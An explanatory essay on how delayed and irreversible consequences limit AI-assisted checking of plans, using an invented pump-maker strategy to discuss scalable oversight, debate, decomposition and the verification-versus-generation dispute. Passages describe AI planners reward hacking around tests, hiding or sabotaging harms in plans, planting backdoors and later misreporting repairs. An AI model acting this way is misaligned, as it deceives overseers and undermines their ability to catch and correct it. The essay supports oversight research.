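# Delayed and irreversible consequences as limits on AI-assisted evaluation of plans

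## Checking a plan before its results are known

Suppose an AI system draws up a ten-year strategy for a company that makes industrial pumps. It recommends closing two of the company's five factories, buying a small software business and earning most of the company's income from service contracts instead of equipment sales. The board has to accept or reject the strategy today. The directors can use other AI systems to search the document for errors, rerun the figures and argue the opposite case, but they cannot check how the service contracts will perform in year seven.

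A large body of software or a programme of research may also prove good or bad long after someone has approved it. Here, a *plan* is any work whose value depends on what happens after it is accepted. The *planner* is the AI system that produces the plan. The *overseer* is the person, team or other AI system that decides whether to accept it. The *horizon* is the time between accepting the plan and seeing the results that matter.

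Company directors already use AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy, according to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026). Directors serve part-time and rely heavily on information from executives. In *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, Jørgensen (2026) and Marlen Heide argue that AI is beginning to narrow the gap in information between directors and executives. The article also reports that 49% of directors are reviewing which decisions should stay with people. But in *Move 37 in the Boardroom*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer Liberty (2026) expects that an AI system will readily write a memo explaining why a terrible acquisition is visionary, if an executive asks in the right way.

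### Advance evaluation and outcome feedback

*Advance evaluation* means judging a plan before anyone knows its results, as the board has to do. *Outcome feedback* means judging a plan by its results. Ought, a research group that worked on AI for reasoning, compares the two in *The spectrum* (2022), using the example of an AI system that advises on business decisions. Developers could train the adviser on trades, product launches and hires, rewarding choices whose returns look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate choices that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has AI tools for examining them thoroughly. Ought also describes a mixture, in which the adviser imitates choices that people made in foresight and an opaque predictor of long-term results picks among those that look about equally good.

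For the board, the important distinction is whether the verdict on a plan comes before or after the plan's consequences. This is easy to confuse with a distinction between two kinds of feedback. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* uses "outcome supervision" for feedback on a final result and "process supervision" for feedback on each step of the reasoning. Feedback on a final result can be immediate, as when a teacher marks the answer to a mathematics problem against a key. A director can also review every step of a ten-year strategy without learning anything about year ten.

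A major attraction of training AI on outcome feedback is that the trainer doesn't need to know the right answer beforehand. Silver and Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), argue for this approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They describe the usual way of training chatbots as "human prejudgement", because an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to. They argue that a system that learns only from such ratings cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue, so they would rather draw rewards from the environment. In one of their examples, a person who has eaten a cake can give better feedback than an expert who has only read the recipe. Another example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and then generated a hundred million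 more by working against a formal proving system.

Trust also depends on outcomes, at least over the long run. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Physicists widely accepted it until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Expert judgement was wrong for decades, but physics advanced because later results corrected the error. The paper notes that this correction works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology.

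People sometimes trust something that has no track record. Ought's example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood. But much of the engineers' understanding of the modules presumably came from earlier tests and spacecraft, so even this advance evaluation relied partly on earlier outcomes.

Plans with long horizons yield few outcomes to judge them by. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* notes that whether a business strategy made money is a fairly clear measure, but that the answer takes a long time to arrive and data points are scarce. The pump maker's strategy will supply one data point in ten years, by which time the market will have changed and the AI system that wrote the strategy will probably be obsolete. Ought considers outcome data expensive or impossible to gather for public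 policy and for forecasts over decades. Data on what happens in the next thirty minutes is much easier to gather. AI systems will therefore probably improve faster at work with quick results, unless somebody finds another way to train them.

Training on either kind of judgement can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on the training signal in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. A common example is a coding system that finds a way round its unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program) and leaves the program broken. Ought expects worse from very capable systems trained on measured outcomes. With enough optimisation, they will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is an easier way to score well than doing the work.

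When a plan is evaluated before its results are known, the weak point is the overseer's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train a system to win human approval, the errors that remain will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. A strategy that such a system wrote for a company's board would look soundest in the areas the directors know how to check.

### Help from other AI systems

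*AI assistance* means help from AI systems in judging a plan. An overseer can use several forms of it together.

The simplest method is critique, in which a second AI system reads the strategy and lists what seems wrong with it, such as a market that the planner counted twice or a competitor's likely response that it ignored. The directors then check the objections, which is usually less work than finding them. The obvious weakness is that an empty list could mean either that the plan is good or that the critic missed something.

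Decomposition splits a question that is too large for anyone to answer into smaller ones. For example, "Will the service business be profitable?" becomes a set of questions about renewal rates, repair costs and the supply of technicians. People or AI systems answer these separately, and someone then has to combine the answers. Ought hopes to handle long-horizon work mainly this way, by reducing a long task to short ones that each make sense alone.

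In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. A director who would never have spotted the weak assumption on page 90 may well recognise it after one system points it out and the other, arguing for the plan, tries to defend it.

The last form of check is an AI evaluator. Developers train it on human judgements of earlier plans, and it then judges new plans far faster than a panel of people could. It can read every draft, while a panel might read only one. It also tends to learn the blind spots of the people whose judgements it was trained on, along with their good sense.

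Researchers usually call such methods scalable oversight. Carlsmith includes decomposition, debate and imitation of human judgements among them, and treats how far they can extend human evaluation as an open question. Carlsmith gives the example of a giant team of ordinary online gig workers who have to evaluate a new piece of string theory. They might not be able to do it even by splitting the problem up and listening to AI debates. Carlsmith allows that human string theorists could have the same difficulty with superhuman research. A board of directors could plausibly be in that position too.

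### Delay and irreversibility

The pump maker's strategy has a long horizon, and some of its recommendations are *irreversible steps*, actions whose effects nobody can undo at an acceptable cost. Either difficulty can occur without the other.

| Example | When the results show | Can anyone undo it? | Use of outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a unit test on a change to a program | Within seconds | Yes, by discarding the change | Corrects this decision |
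| Choosing a software architecture, the division of a program into parts | After months or years | Mostly, at a rising price | Corrects this decision late |
| Deleting data that has no backup | At once | No | Helps only with later decisions |
| Adopting a policy that locks in an institution | After years or decades | No | Comes too late for this decision, and few similar ones follow |

A person who deletes the only copy of the data can see the mistake within a minute and learn from it, but can't get the data back. A poor software architecture is nearly the opposite case. The problem may take two years to become apparent, as each new feature takes more work than the one before, but the team can still rebuild. The more they build on it, the more they will have to redo, so the choice can become harder to reverse while they wait for results. This is why the table has "mostly" in that row.

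AI systems that act through tools can take irreversible steps quickly. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how chatbots and agents may respond to hostile instructions planted in text they read. A chatbot may produce a misleading answer, while an agent with access to tools may run unauthorised code, leak data or do something in the world that nobody can undo.

A real strategy includes decisions from every part of the table. The pump maker can reverse a price change next quarter, but it can't easily reassemble the skilled workforce of a factory it has closed. In a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions can do much harm before someone corrects the system, a board can accept a doubtful plan and learn from the results. The factory closures deserve closer examination in advance, even if they are a small part of the document.

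### Does the planner's lead matter, or its ability?

The *capability gap* is how much more capable the planner is than the AI-assisted overseer. It differs from the "oversight gap" in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. An organisation with very capable reviewers can have a wide oversight gap because it skips reviews to save money.

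On one view, detection depends on the planner's lead. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes the change that comes with it: a person who can follow a system's work can tell directly whether something is wrong, but the work of a smarter system may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give the idea a mathematical form. They model oversight as a game between a Guard, who oversees, and a Houdini, who tries to get something past the Guard. Each has an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have, and the Guard's chance of winning is

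p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G is the Guard's score and H is Houdini's. Only the difference between the scores enters. If they are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If Houdini leads by 400 points, the Guard has one chance in eleven, and that holds for scores of 1,000 and 1,400 just as it does for 2,000 and 2,400.

This view is encouraging because it means overseers could keep up with planners of any strength by improving their own assistance. Proposals to have each generation of AI help make a slightly stronger successor safe rely on a similar hope. Bowkis and colleagues, who are sceptical of such a programme, say the hope is to keep the capability gap small at every stage.

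On the other view, the planner's ability is what matters, regardless of who is watching. Redwood Research, a safety research group, leans this way in part of its analysis. Its post *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* ties the danger to a model's capacity for opaque reasoning, which is reasoning that leaves no trace people can read. As that capacity grows, the model becomes more likely to work against its developers without their detecting it or training it out. A second post, *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, argues that less capable AI systems are generally easier to oversee on a given task, and recommends handing safety work to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires.

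Redwood Research writes mostly about deception, which is different from an honest planner's mistakes. But an example of Carlsmith's suggests how a planner's absolute ability could weaken a check in either case. A police investigator believes Bob's alibi partly because Bob could hardly have invented so much consistent detail. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could have invented it, so the detail would no longer count for much, even if a sharper investigator might turn up other evidence. Similarly, a polished 300-page strategy is some evidence of care when a human consultant wrote it, but much weaker evidence when the writer can produce polish without effort.

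The two views are closer than they look. In the model of Engels and colleagues, a player's score at the oversight game depends on its general ability. The score is flat below a threshold, rises linearly above it, then flattens again once further ability brings no benefit. The slopes can differ for Guard and Houdini. Suppose each point of general ability adds two points to Houdini's skill at hiding flaws but only one to Guard's skill at finding them. If both gain 100 points of general ability, the gap between them stays the same, but Houdini's game score rises by 100 points more than Guard's. A fixed gap in general ability therefore gives a fixed chance of detection only if the two slopes are equal, and there is no reason to assume that they are for every task.

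What the pump maker's board should do depends on which view is right. If the lead is what matters, the board should buy better assistants, but if absolute ability matters, it should consider asking a weaker system for a simpler plan.

Both views attribute the difficulty to ability, but the board's problem may have a different cause. There is an argument that nobody, however able, can inspect consequences before they happen. If it is correct, an overseer as capable as the planner could still miss a flaw, even if the planner were no cleverer than a competent consultant. Does delay or irreversibility limit advance evaluation regardless of the capability gap and the planner's absolute ability?

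That question arises under different conditions in strategy, codebases and research programmes. Strategy, in companies and in public policy, has the longest horizons and the fewest comparable cases. Codebases, by contrast, provide a great deal of evidence quickly. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that diagnose and fix problems across entire repositories, and automatic tests can check much of their work within minutes. Those tests don't establish whether the program can accommodate the changes people will want in five years. In a research programme, a single experiment may produce results within a week, but it can take years to learn whether the choice of research directions was right. Bowkis and colleagues count choosing those directions among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically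 flawed.

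## Why some failures might escape any check made in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, argued in the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people cannot judge the plans of a very capable AI system by inspecting them. The essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect that such a system would kill everyone. Four of its points (28, 29, 30 and 36) concern checking. As premises and a conclusion, they run roughly like this:

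1. The planner is more capable than the overseer in the field the plan concerns, so it considers options and consequences that the overseer would not think of.
2. The plan produces its results by way of the real world, which nobody fully understands.
3. A plan that does something people cannot already do relies on facts that the planner has worked out and the overseer does not know.
4. Someone who does not know the regularities that a design exploits cannot tell what it will do, even with the whole design in view.
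5. Therefore an overseer cannot establish, by inspecting such a plan, that its consequences will be good.

Yudkowsky's example of an unknown regularity is the air conditioner. A person from the thirteenth century could study a correct design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physics not yet discovered. Yudkowsky thinks people understand their own minds about as poorly as that person understood physics, so a superhuman system might manipulate them with a strategy they would not recognise even if they saw it written down.

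The argument is narrower than it first appears. Yudkowsky says that nothing on the list is impossible in principle, and that the difficulty lies in what people can do in practice, on a first dangerous attempt that has to succeed. He is also discussing plans powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. By contrast, an ordinary plan, such as a strategy for a pump company, may contain only facts that an industry analyst could look up.

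Most of the argument applies only while the overseer knows less than the planner. The premise about the real world would apply even if the overseer caught up. A board that knew everything the planner knew would still have only a document to judge, and the results of the service contracts would still be seven years away.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, replied directly to the claim that people couldn't verify such plans. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) calls it probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In research and development, he writes, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also expects the first very powerful systems to learn on small tasks with short feedback loops and then combine those skills in large projects. If so, an overseer would see a long trail of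 intermediate work, much of it testable. Developers could also train some AI systems to raise compelling objections to other systems' proposals.

Christiano states most of these disagreements without arguing for them. In a footnote to the essay, he concedes that even if an overseer has reliable observations of the world, many bad actions have no consequences that people could recognise for many years. By the time the consequences appear, the world may be too complex for people to tell whether they are good or bad. He also concedes in the footnote that an AI system might tamper with its sensors by exploiting facts so unfamiliar that people would not notice, however long they examined the proposed actions. This is similar to the air conditioner example. Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about delayed harms than the rest of their exchange suggests.

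### Is checking easier than producing?

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made the fullest case that evaluating research takes less effort or skill than doing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), he wanted AI systems to do most of the research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) while people concentrated on evaluating it. That division of labour only makes sense if evaluation is easier.

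Leike's evidence comes mostly from ordinary life. Football spectators can tell which side is winning, though few of them could play at that level. Buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend far less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. If their assessments were worthless, promotions and dismissals would be close to random.

The most quantitative example is the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. A paper there takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and four reviewers about twelve hours in total to review, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Chance could account for much of that agreement, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, about the conference's usual rate, would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also shows only that the committees respond to the same features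 of a paper, which may not be the features that make it true. Leike acknowledges doubts about whether the conference's papers advance knowledge.

Another argument is that if evaluating alignment research were no easier than doing it, a human researcher who found a solution could not convince anyone else to use it. This seems right but incomplete, because people convince each other partly by being trustworthy, and a colleague's honest proposal is less likely to contain a flaw that someone chose because it is hard to see.

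Leike also lists exceptions, where checking something is harder than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Hashing a picture of a dog, or scrambling it into a short string of data, is easy, but telling whether a given string came from a picture of a dog is very hard. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need a laboratory to learn what is in the bottle, and the market is full of poor products.

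The most important caveat here is that evaluation may depend on feedback from the world. Leike asks whether reviewing code is still easier than writing it if the reviewer isn't allowed to run it, and leaves the question open. A cautious reviewer might have to avoid running the code, because doing so could trigger a hidden attack. Rewriting the program from scratch might then be easier than finding the flaw. A board reviewing a ten-year strategy is in much the same position, since it can read the strategy but can't try it out first.

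By 2026 Leike was working at Anthropic and was more optimistic about alignment in general, but much less had changed on this point. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reports that the team made little progress on tasks that are both hard and fuzzy, despite spending a good part of 2025 on them. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable labels don't benefit from extra reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve.

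### P versus NP and the algorithms of October 2026

Leike also appeals to the conjecture that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In 3-SAT, a standard example of an NP problem, the task is to decide whether *n* switches can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition mentions three switches and holds if at least one of them is in the position stated for it. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the list, but finding one that meets every condition could mean trying all 2^n settings.

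For about a quarter of a century, many theorists assumed something stronger about 3-SAT, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the worst-case time for solving the problem grows exponentially with *n*. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the news within days on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives a short account of the hypothesis and its refutation. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presented another algorithm, whose exponent becomes negligible beside *n* as *n* grows. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder, and has a computer-checked proof.

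These results narrowed the known gap between solving 3-SAT and checking a solution, but only for enormous inputs. In Aaronson's formula, halving the ratio of the exponent to *n* means raising *n* to the fourth power. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The running time still outgrows every polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. In practice, checking a 3-SAT solution is still easier than finding one. But the theoretical support for this is a conjecture, and a related conjecture that experts had relied on for decades has just turned out to be false.

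### A program that is easier to write than to check

Even a proof that P and NP differ would be of little use to the board, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. As the alignment researcher John Wentworth observes in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the slogan that checking is easier than finding then means only that this is true among problems where checking is easy.

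Wentworth uses the halting problem as a counterexample in which producing an example is easy but no general method can check one. A single line that prints "hello" is enough to make a program that eventually stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

One answer is to require a program's writer to supply more than the program itself. The newsletter Computer Things points out that if the writer claims a program stops and states how many steps it takes, a checker can run it for that many steps and see whether it stops. An overseer could likewise require a planner to give its reasons in a form the overseer can check.

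Christiano replies to the post that an overseer does not have to judge every program, because the overseer can send back any that is too hard to follow. Christiano compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If someone delivers a pile that is barely taller than that, it would be hard to measure precisely, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who asked for a program that stops and received one that searches arithmetic for a contradiction could say "try again".

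This is good advice for the pump maker. If the directors can't follow the argument for closing the factories, they can ask for a simpler one or keep the factories open. But an overseer who accepts only what they can follow gives up any plan whose merit depends on something they can't follow. If Yudkowsky is right, those are the plans that would make a superhuman planner worth having. How much an overseer loses this way depends on what they want from the planner. The pump maker may lose little, but a health ministry could lose a great deal by turning down an effective treatment programme it couldn't understand.

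The rule also doesn't protect against a plan that the overseer thinks they understand but doesn't. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. The gap in it was an honest mistake, but mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years before one of them noticed.

Wentworth thinks checking becomes hard when there is deliberate deception or when a claim covers all cases. Showing that a program is secure, for example, means ruling out every attack, while one working attack is enough to show that it is insecure. Wentworth adds that peer review looks easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything; if missing an error carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would consider themselves competent to review. Christiano replies that nobody would then be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI only requires a meaningful chance of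 catching fraud. That standard is reasonable when the stakes are low, but it is less reassuring for a board making a one-time decision to close its factories.

Christiano's main answer to the problem of covering all cases is critique by other AI systems, which relies on flaws being easy to confirm once pointed out. Leike's (2023) talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* applies the same idea to bugs in a large codebase. Another commenter on Wentworth's post objected that this process never provides assurance, because after any number of rounds of finding and fixing flaws, the overseer still can't be sure that none remain when a critic finds none. Leike also considers knowing when to trust the assistant one of the main unsolved parts of the approach.

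Christiano then asked for examples of software flaws that remain hard to recognise after someone has pointed them out. Christiano had looked at some results of the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly with help. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so the lack of known examples proves little. Neither persuaded the other, and in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that their views differ because they disagree about how easy verification is.

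In Christiano's argument about software, Alice can also demonstrate a system's weakness by breaking in, even if nobody can follow her reasoning. Two directors who disagree about the service contracts can't settle the matter this year with a similar demonstration.

### Recognising a good result and predicting one

In most everyday cases where checking is easy, the result already exists. The spectator watches the match and the phone buyer holds the phone. Someone checking a solution to a 3-SAT problem puts in the values and sees whether the conditions hold. Even Yudkowsky's air conditioner fits this pattern, because a thirteenth-century visitor could not predict anything from the drawings but would know within a minute of switching the machine on that it cools the room.

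A board that evaluates a strategy in advance has to predict its result, and producing the strategy also consisted largely of prediction. The planner had to estimate how customers would respond to service contracts, and a director who wants to check that estimate has to make the same one. There is little reason to expect checking to be easier on such points. The planner's estimate may not be much better than the director's, because the planner cannot observe year seven either. Other parts of the strategy are easier to check. Directors can recognise today that the planner counted a market twice, or that a proposed factory closure breaks an existing contract.

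Competitors make a plan harder to check. A price cut is wise only if the company has a good answer to each likely response from a rival, and then to whatever the rival does next. Computer scientists place many questions of this form in a class called PSPACE, which contains NP and is probably much larger. A typical example is deciding which player can force a win in a suitably generalised board game. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that asking whether a series of actions is the first half of a plan to seize power is also closer to PSPACE than to NP. For such questions, nobody knows of a short proof that a checker could read once. However, theorems about debate between AI systems show that a limited judge can still reach the right answer in idealised conditions.

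Public policy combines these difficulties. Asked in the 2023 talk how well human institutions evaluate very complex work, Leike wondered whether anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good. Governments have tried many economic policies and know roughly what happened afterwards, but economists still argue about which ones worked. If people cannot always recognise a good policy even with its results, identifying one in advance must be at least as hard.

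### Three kinds of hidden flaw

A *foreseeable flaw* is one that an ideal evaluator could find from information that exists when the overseer decides, even if nobody alive would spot it. The planner and the overseer both miss some foreseeable flaws, and only the planner knows about others. Unforeseeable flaws depend on something that no evaluator could learn before the decision.

| Flaw | Example for the pump maker | Effect of a more capable overseer | Effect of a less capable planner |
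|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could foresee it | In year five a chemist discovers a coating that triples the life of a pump, and income from repairs collapses | None | Little or none |
| Foreseeable, but everyone missed it | A published study of corrosion implies that the pumps' seals will fail early in salt water | Fewer such flaws get through | Possibly more such flaws |
| The planner knew and the overseer did not | The planner worked out that the software business will soon lose its largest customer, and left this out | Fewer such flaws get through | Fewer such flaws |

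The capability gap can narrow in two ways, with different effects on mistakes that everybody misses. If the board gets better assistants, somebody may find the corrosion study. If the board instead asks a weaker system to write the strategy, the gap narrows just as much, but nobody is more likely to find the study, and the weaker planner may make additional mistakes. The number of mistakes that everybody misses therefore depends on the ability of the most capable person or system involved. The size of the gap matters mainly for things that only the planner knows.

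A planner that is no more capable than its overseer can still know something the overseer doesn't, because it made the object under review. Someone who hashes a picture of a dog knows which image produced the string, but an equally clever stranger does not. In Leike's example from AI research, someone who controls only the randomness used to train a model can plant a backdoor in it, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will approve the training code. In cryptographic theory, there can even be hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection would find. This result depends on assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve, and researchers still have to check whether those assumptions hold after the discoveries of 2026.

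Changing either party's ability does not affect the chemist's discovery, because nobody has made it at the time of the decision. Better evaluators find more of the foreseeable flaws, but to make more flaws foreseeable, someone has to produce new information, for example by running a trial or waiting.

### A hundred plans

Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose planners submit 100 plans, 10 of which have a fatal flaw. Six of the flaws are foreseeable and four are not. Suppose also that the overseer never rejects a sound plan.

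An overseer who catches three of the foreseeable flaws approves 97 plans, and 7 of those are bad, or 7.2%. A perfect overseer catches all six, approves 94 plans and still lets through 4 bad ones, or 4.3%. In general, an overseer who catches *c* flaws approves a set of plans in which the bad share is

(10 − c) / (100 − c),

and *c* cannot exceed 6. No further help in judging these plans lowers the figure below 4.3%, because on the day of the decision the four bad plans look exactly like the ninety good ones. If the four had something visible in common, such as heavy debt, an evaluator could use it, and their flaws would then be at least partly foreseeable.

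The overseer can still estimate the remaining risk in money. If a fatal flaw costs £20 million, the four unforeseeable ones cost £80 million in all, or about £850,000 for each plan that a perfect overseer approves. A company could set that sum aside, insure against the loss or turn down any plan whose expected profit doesn't cover it. Catching the other three foreseeable flaws would save £60 million over the hundred plans, so checking that catches them is worth at most that much.

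Real companies would struggle to fill in the numbers because records of a hundred comparable ten-year plans rarely exist and the accuracy of long-range forecasts is limited. When a plan fails, people also have to judge whether anyone could have foreseen the failure, and many things look obvious in hindsight. The estimate also assumes that future plans will fail at about the same rate as past ones, which may be fair if flaws arise by accident but is a poor assumption if something is choosing them.

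### Do delays hide intentions as well as failures?

According to one hopeful argument, unforeseeable flaws must be accidents. A planner that deliberately conceals a harm must expect it, so the information needed to foresee the harm exists when the overseer decides, and a good enough evaluator with access to that information could find the flaw. If the argument is correct, delay alone can hide accidental flaws but not sabotage. In the example, the four unforeseeable flaws would be bad luck, which the company can price, and any sabotage would be among the six flaws that better oversight could catch.

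The argument seems correct, but it covers only a specific harm that the planner has in mind when it writes the plan. A plan can be dangerous in at least three other ways.

Training can select for flaws that nobody, including the planner, knows about. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors that survive training for approval to be mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. These errors can come from habits, without the system representing the harm anywhere. If the developers also reward good results after two years, training will favour strategies that do well for two years, including some that do so at the expense of results in year seven. The resulting plans could look designed to fail late even if nobody intended it.

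It is hard to say how strong this effect is in practice. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes a tendency in current systems to pursue apparent success, which training could produce if it rewards looking successful. The post also reports that these systems barely seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing, though it attributes this partly to separate causes. These are impressions from using the systems, and they concern low effort more than hidden flaws.

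Some alignment researchers make the same point by counting. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the documents that would persuade a reviewer are also correct, so selecting for persuasiveness does almost nothing to select for truth. But this argument would apply equally to human authors, and people who try to write persuasive proposals often do write sound ones, because doing the work properly is one of the easier ways to persuade a careful reader. How a planner arrives at its documents therefore matters more than how many bad documents are possible. The pressure towards soundness also depends on the reader, and will be weakest where readers cannot check.

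A planner can also raise the odds of harm without knowing what form the harm will take. One that wants the pump maker to fail could recommend a single supplier for a critical part, a smaller stock of spares and a lower cash reserve. These changes leave the company more vulnerable to a strike, a flood or a recession, even if the planner has no idea which will happen. Each recommendation saves money and has a respectable justification, and if a flood then causes the failure, nobody could have foreseen it.

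The hopeful argument can account for part of this case. A capable evaluator could have objected to the plan in advance, because the company's fragility was foreseeable even though the flood was not. But the objection would be about prudence and would reveal little about motive, since honest managers cut reserves too. The plans' results would also take a long time to reveal a motive. By the usual statistical standards, telling a failure rate of 8% from one of 4% takes the outcomes of roughly two hundred plans, which is more ten-year strategies than any company will ever complete.

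Finally, the planner may form a harmful intention only after the plan is approved. Suppose the system that wrote the strategy goes on to run the service contracts and maintain the software that monitors them. When the board approves the strategy, the system intends no harm and has written the plan honestly. In year four its situation changes, or its developers retrain it, and it finds that it can gain by misreporting the repairs. Even a perfect reading of the plan in year zero would not have revealed this intention, because it did not exist yet. Examining the system's general dispositions might have given some warning, but that is a different task from checking the plan.

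The board can see from the start how much power the strategy gives its author. It can refuse to let the system that runs the contracts also run the software that reports on them. This removes one opportunity, but the company will probably want an AI system to handle the reporting too. The obvious candidate may be another copy of the same model.

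## Breaking a prediction into parts a person can check

The pump maker's strategy also recommends buying pump casings from a different foundry. The planner claims that moving production to a new supplier will raise profit over ten years. The company now buys 40,000 casings a year at £100 each, and the new foundry offers them at £85, a saving of £600,000 a year. New moulds, testing and a few months of paying both foundries would cost £1.2 million. The planner multiplies the saving by ten, subtracts the cost of the move and reports a gain of £4.8 million. (These are invented figures, and they ignore interest.)

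A director can't tell whether £4.8 million is right by looking at it, so an AI assistant splits the claim into smaller ones. The first split follows the arithmetic of profit. The move pays if the company saves more on price than it loses on the move itself, on faulty casings and on anything its competitors do in response. The saving on price depends in turn on how many casings the company needs and how long the foundry holds its price. The assistant goes on like this until a person could look up the answer to each question, or until further splitting stops helping. Three of the questions at the bottom are these:

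| Question | What can answer it today | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the contract fix the price for all ten years? | The contract | No, only for five |
| How many more casings will be faulty than at present? | The foundry's delivery records with other customers | About 2 in every 100 |
| When the contract ends, will a rival outbid the company for the foundry's capacity in year six? | Nothing, though similar cases give a rough figure | Rivals did so in 3 of 8 cases |

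A person who checks the contract and the delivery records can find two mistakes. The planner assumed that the £85 price would hold for ten years, and it left out the faulty casings, which cost £250 each to put right, or £200,000 a year in total. Even if the foundry renews the contract at the same price, the cost of the faulty casings reduces the gain from £4.8 million to £2.8 million. Both mistakes were foreseeable, because the information was available before the board decided.

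The assistant could split the question about the rival further, by asking whether the rival will have the money and whether its managers will want the capacity, but those questions are also about year six. Past cases help more. Three out of eight, or 37.5%, is a reasonable starting estimate, but with so few cases, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 76%.

### How a debate picks out the disputed part

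A full breakdown soon becomes too large for a board to check. If each question splits into five, six levels of splitting produce 15,625 questions at the bottom. Debate is a way to settle the claim by answering only a few of them.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Neither system has to defend an assigned position, so both may give the same answer.

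In the paper's example, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every possible destination, because each debater attacks the weakest point it can find in the other's case. In a debate about the foundry, a critic would challenge the planner's assumption about the price, and a director would read one clause of the contract to check it.

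Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They also prove that in an idealised version of the game, where both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE. This large class includes questions about forced wins in board games.

For example, Alice claims to know the result of a calculation with a million steps. Bob asks for her result at the halfway point and says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on the half he chose until, after about twenty rounds, only one step is left, and the judge checks it. Alice can't defend a false result, because at least one half of a wrong calculation must contain an error and Bob can always find it.

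The judge must be able to check that last step. Irving and colleagues observe that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed. The board has a similar problem because it won't learn the rival's decision for six years. Two excellent debaters could give the directors many good reasons on each side without helping them tell who is right.

Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater that admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. The reward has to be limited, because debate would be useless if a debater could always win by arguing that nobody knows. The rule would help the board with the question about its rival. If both debaters agree that nobody knows what the rival will do, the directors can stop listening to predictions and ask how much the rival's actions matter.

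### Debaters with limited computing power

Real AI systems have limited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces games in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. In one version, the first debater writes out every step of an argument, the second points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

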